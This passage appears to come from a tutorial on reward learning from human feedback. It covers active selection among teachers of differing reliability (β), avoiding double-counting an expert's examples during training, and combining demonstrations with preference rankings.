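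Freedman and colleagues developed an algorithm that decides at each step whether to act on what it knows or ask a question, and whom to ask. In their main test, it recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which kinds of paper are more relevant. The professors' β values, which measure how reliably they answer, are 0, 0.01 and 50. Over 1,000 steps on each of 20 problems, the algorithm learned the relevance scores much more accurately when it could choose the professor than when the professor was picked at random. It also beat simpler methods that collected all their answers first, but those methods relied on the professor with a β of 0.01, whose answers are barely better than a coin toss, so the comparison with random choice is better evidence.

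The most reliable teacher is not always the most useful. A professor with a β of 50 always prefers the more relevant paper, whether it is ahead by 1 point or by 3, so the answers show which paper is better but not by how much. Someone with a β of 0.5 picks the better paper 62% of the time when the gap is 1 point and 82% of the time when it is 3, so repeated answers also show the size of the gap. With a β of 0.01, the figures are 50.2% and 50.7%, and telling them apart would take tens of thousands of answers.

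### Counting an expert's example only once

The label on an expert's example and the fact that the expert chose it are both legitimate evidence for training, but it is easy to count one of them twice.

When the user picked three formal replies from the log, the size principle already favoured "formal only" by 27 to 1. If a developer then gives expert-chosen examples a weight of 3 because they are more informative, this cubes the odds to 19,683 to 1, even though the user still picked only three replies. A higher weight would make sense as a rough substitute for modelling the user's choice, but not in addition to it.

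The same thing can happen when a developer uses one example in several stages of training. The developer might fine-tune a model on an expert's reply, then use that reply as the preferred option in a comparison with one of the model's own. The second stage adds new evidence if the expert compared the two replies, but if the developer just assumed that the expert's was better, both stages rely on the same judgement.

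*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes a less clear-cut case. The robot uses a demonstration to form its initial belief, then includes the same demonstration as an option in its first question. The person ranks it against two new options, and their favourite carries over to the next question. This keeps at least one reasonable option in every question and lets the person reject the demonstration if it went badly.

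The ranking counts as separate evidence only if the person reconsiders the demonstration when ranking it. In the example with reward functions A and B, a user who writes a short reply and later chooses it over a detailed one would raise the assistant's confidence in A to 88%, with β = 1 for both the demonstration and the choice. If the user chose the short reply only because they had written it, the confidence should stay at 73%.
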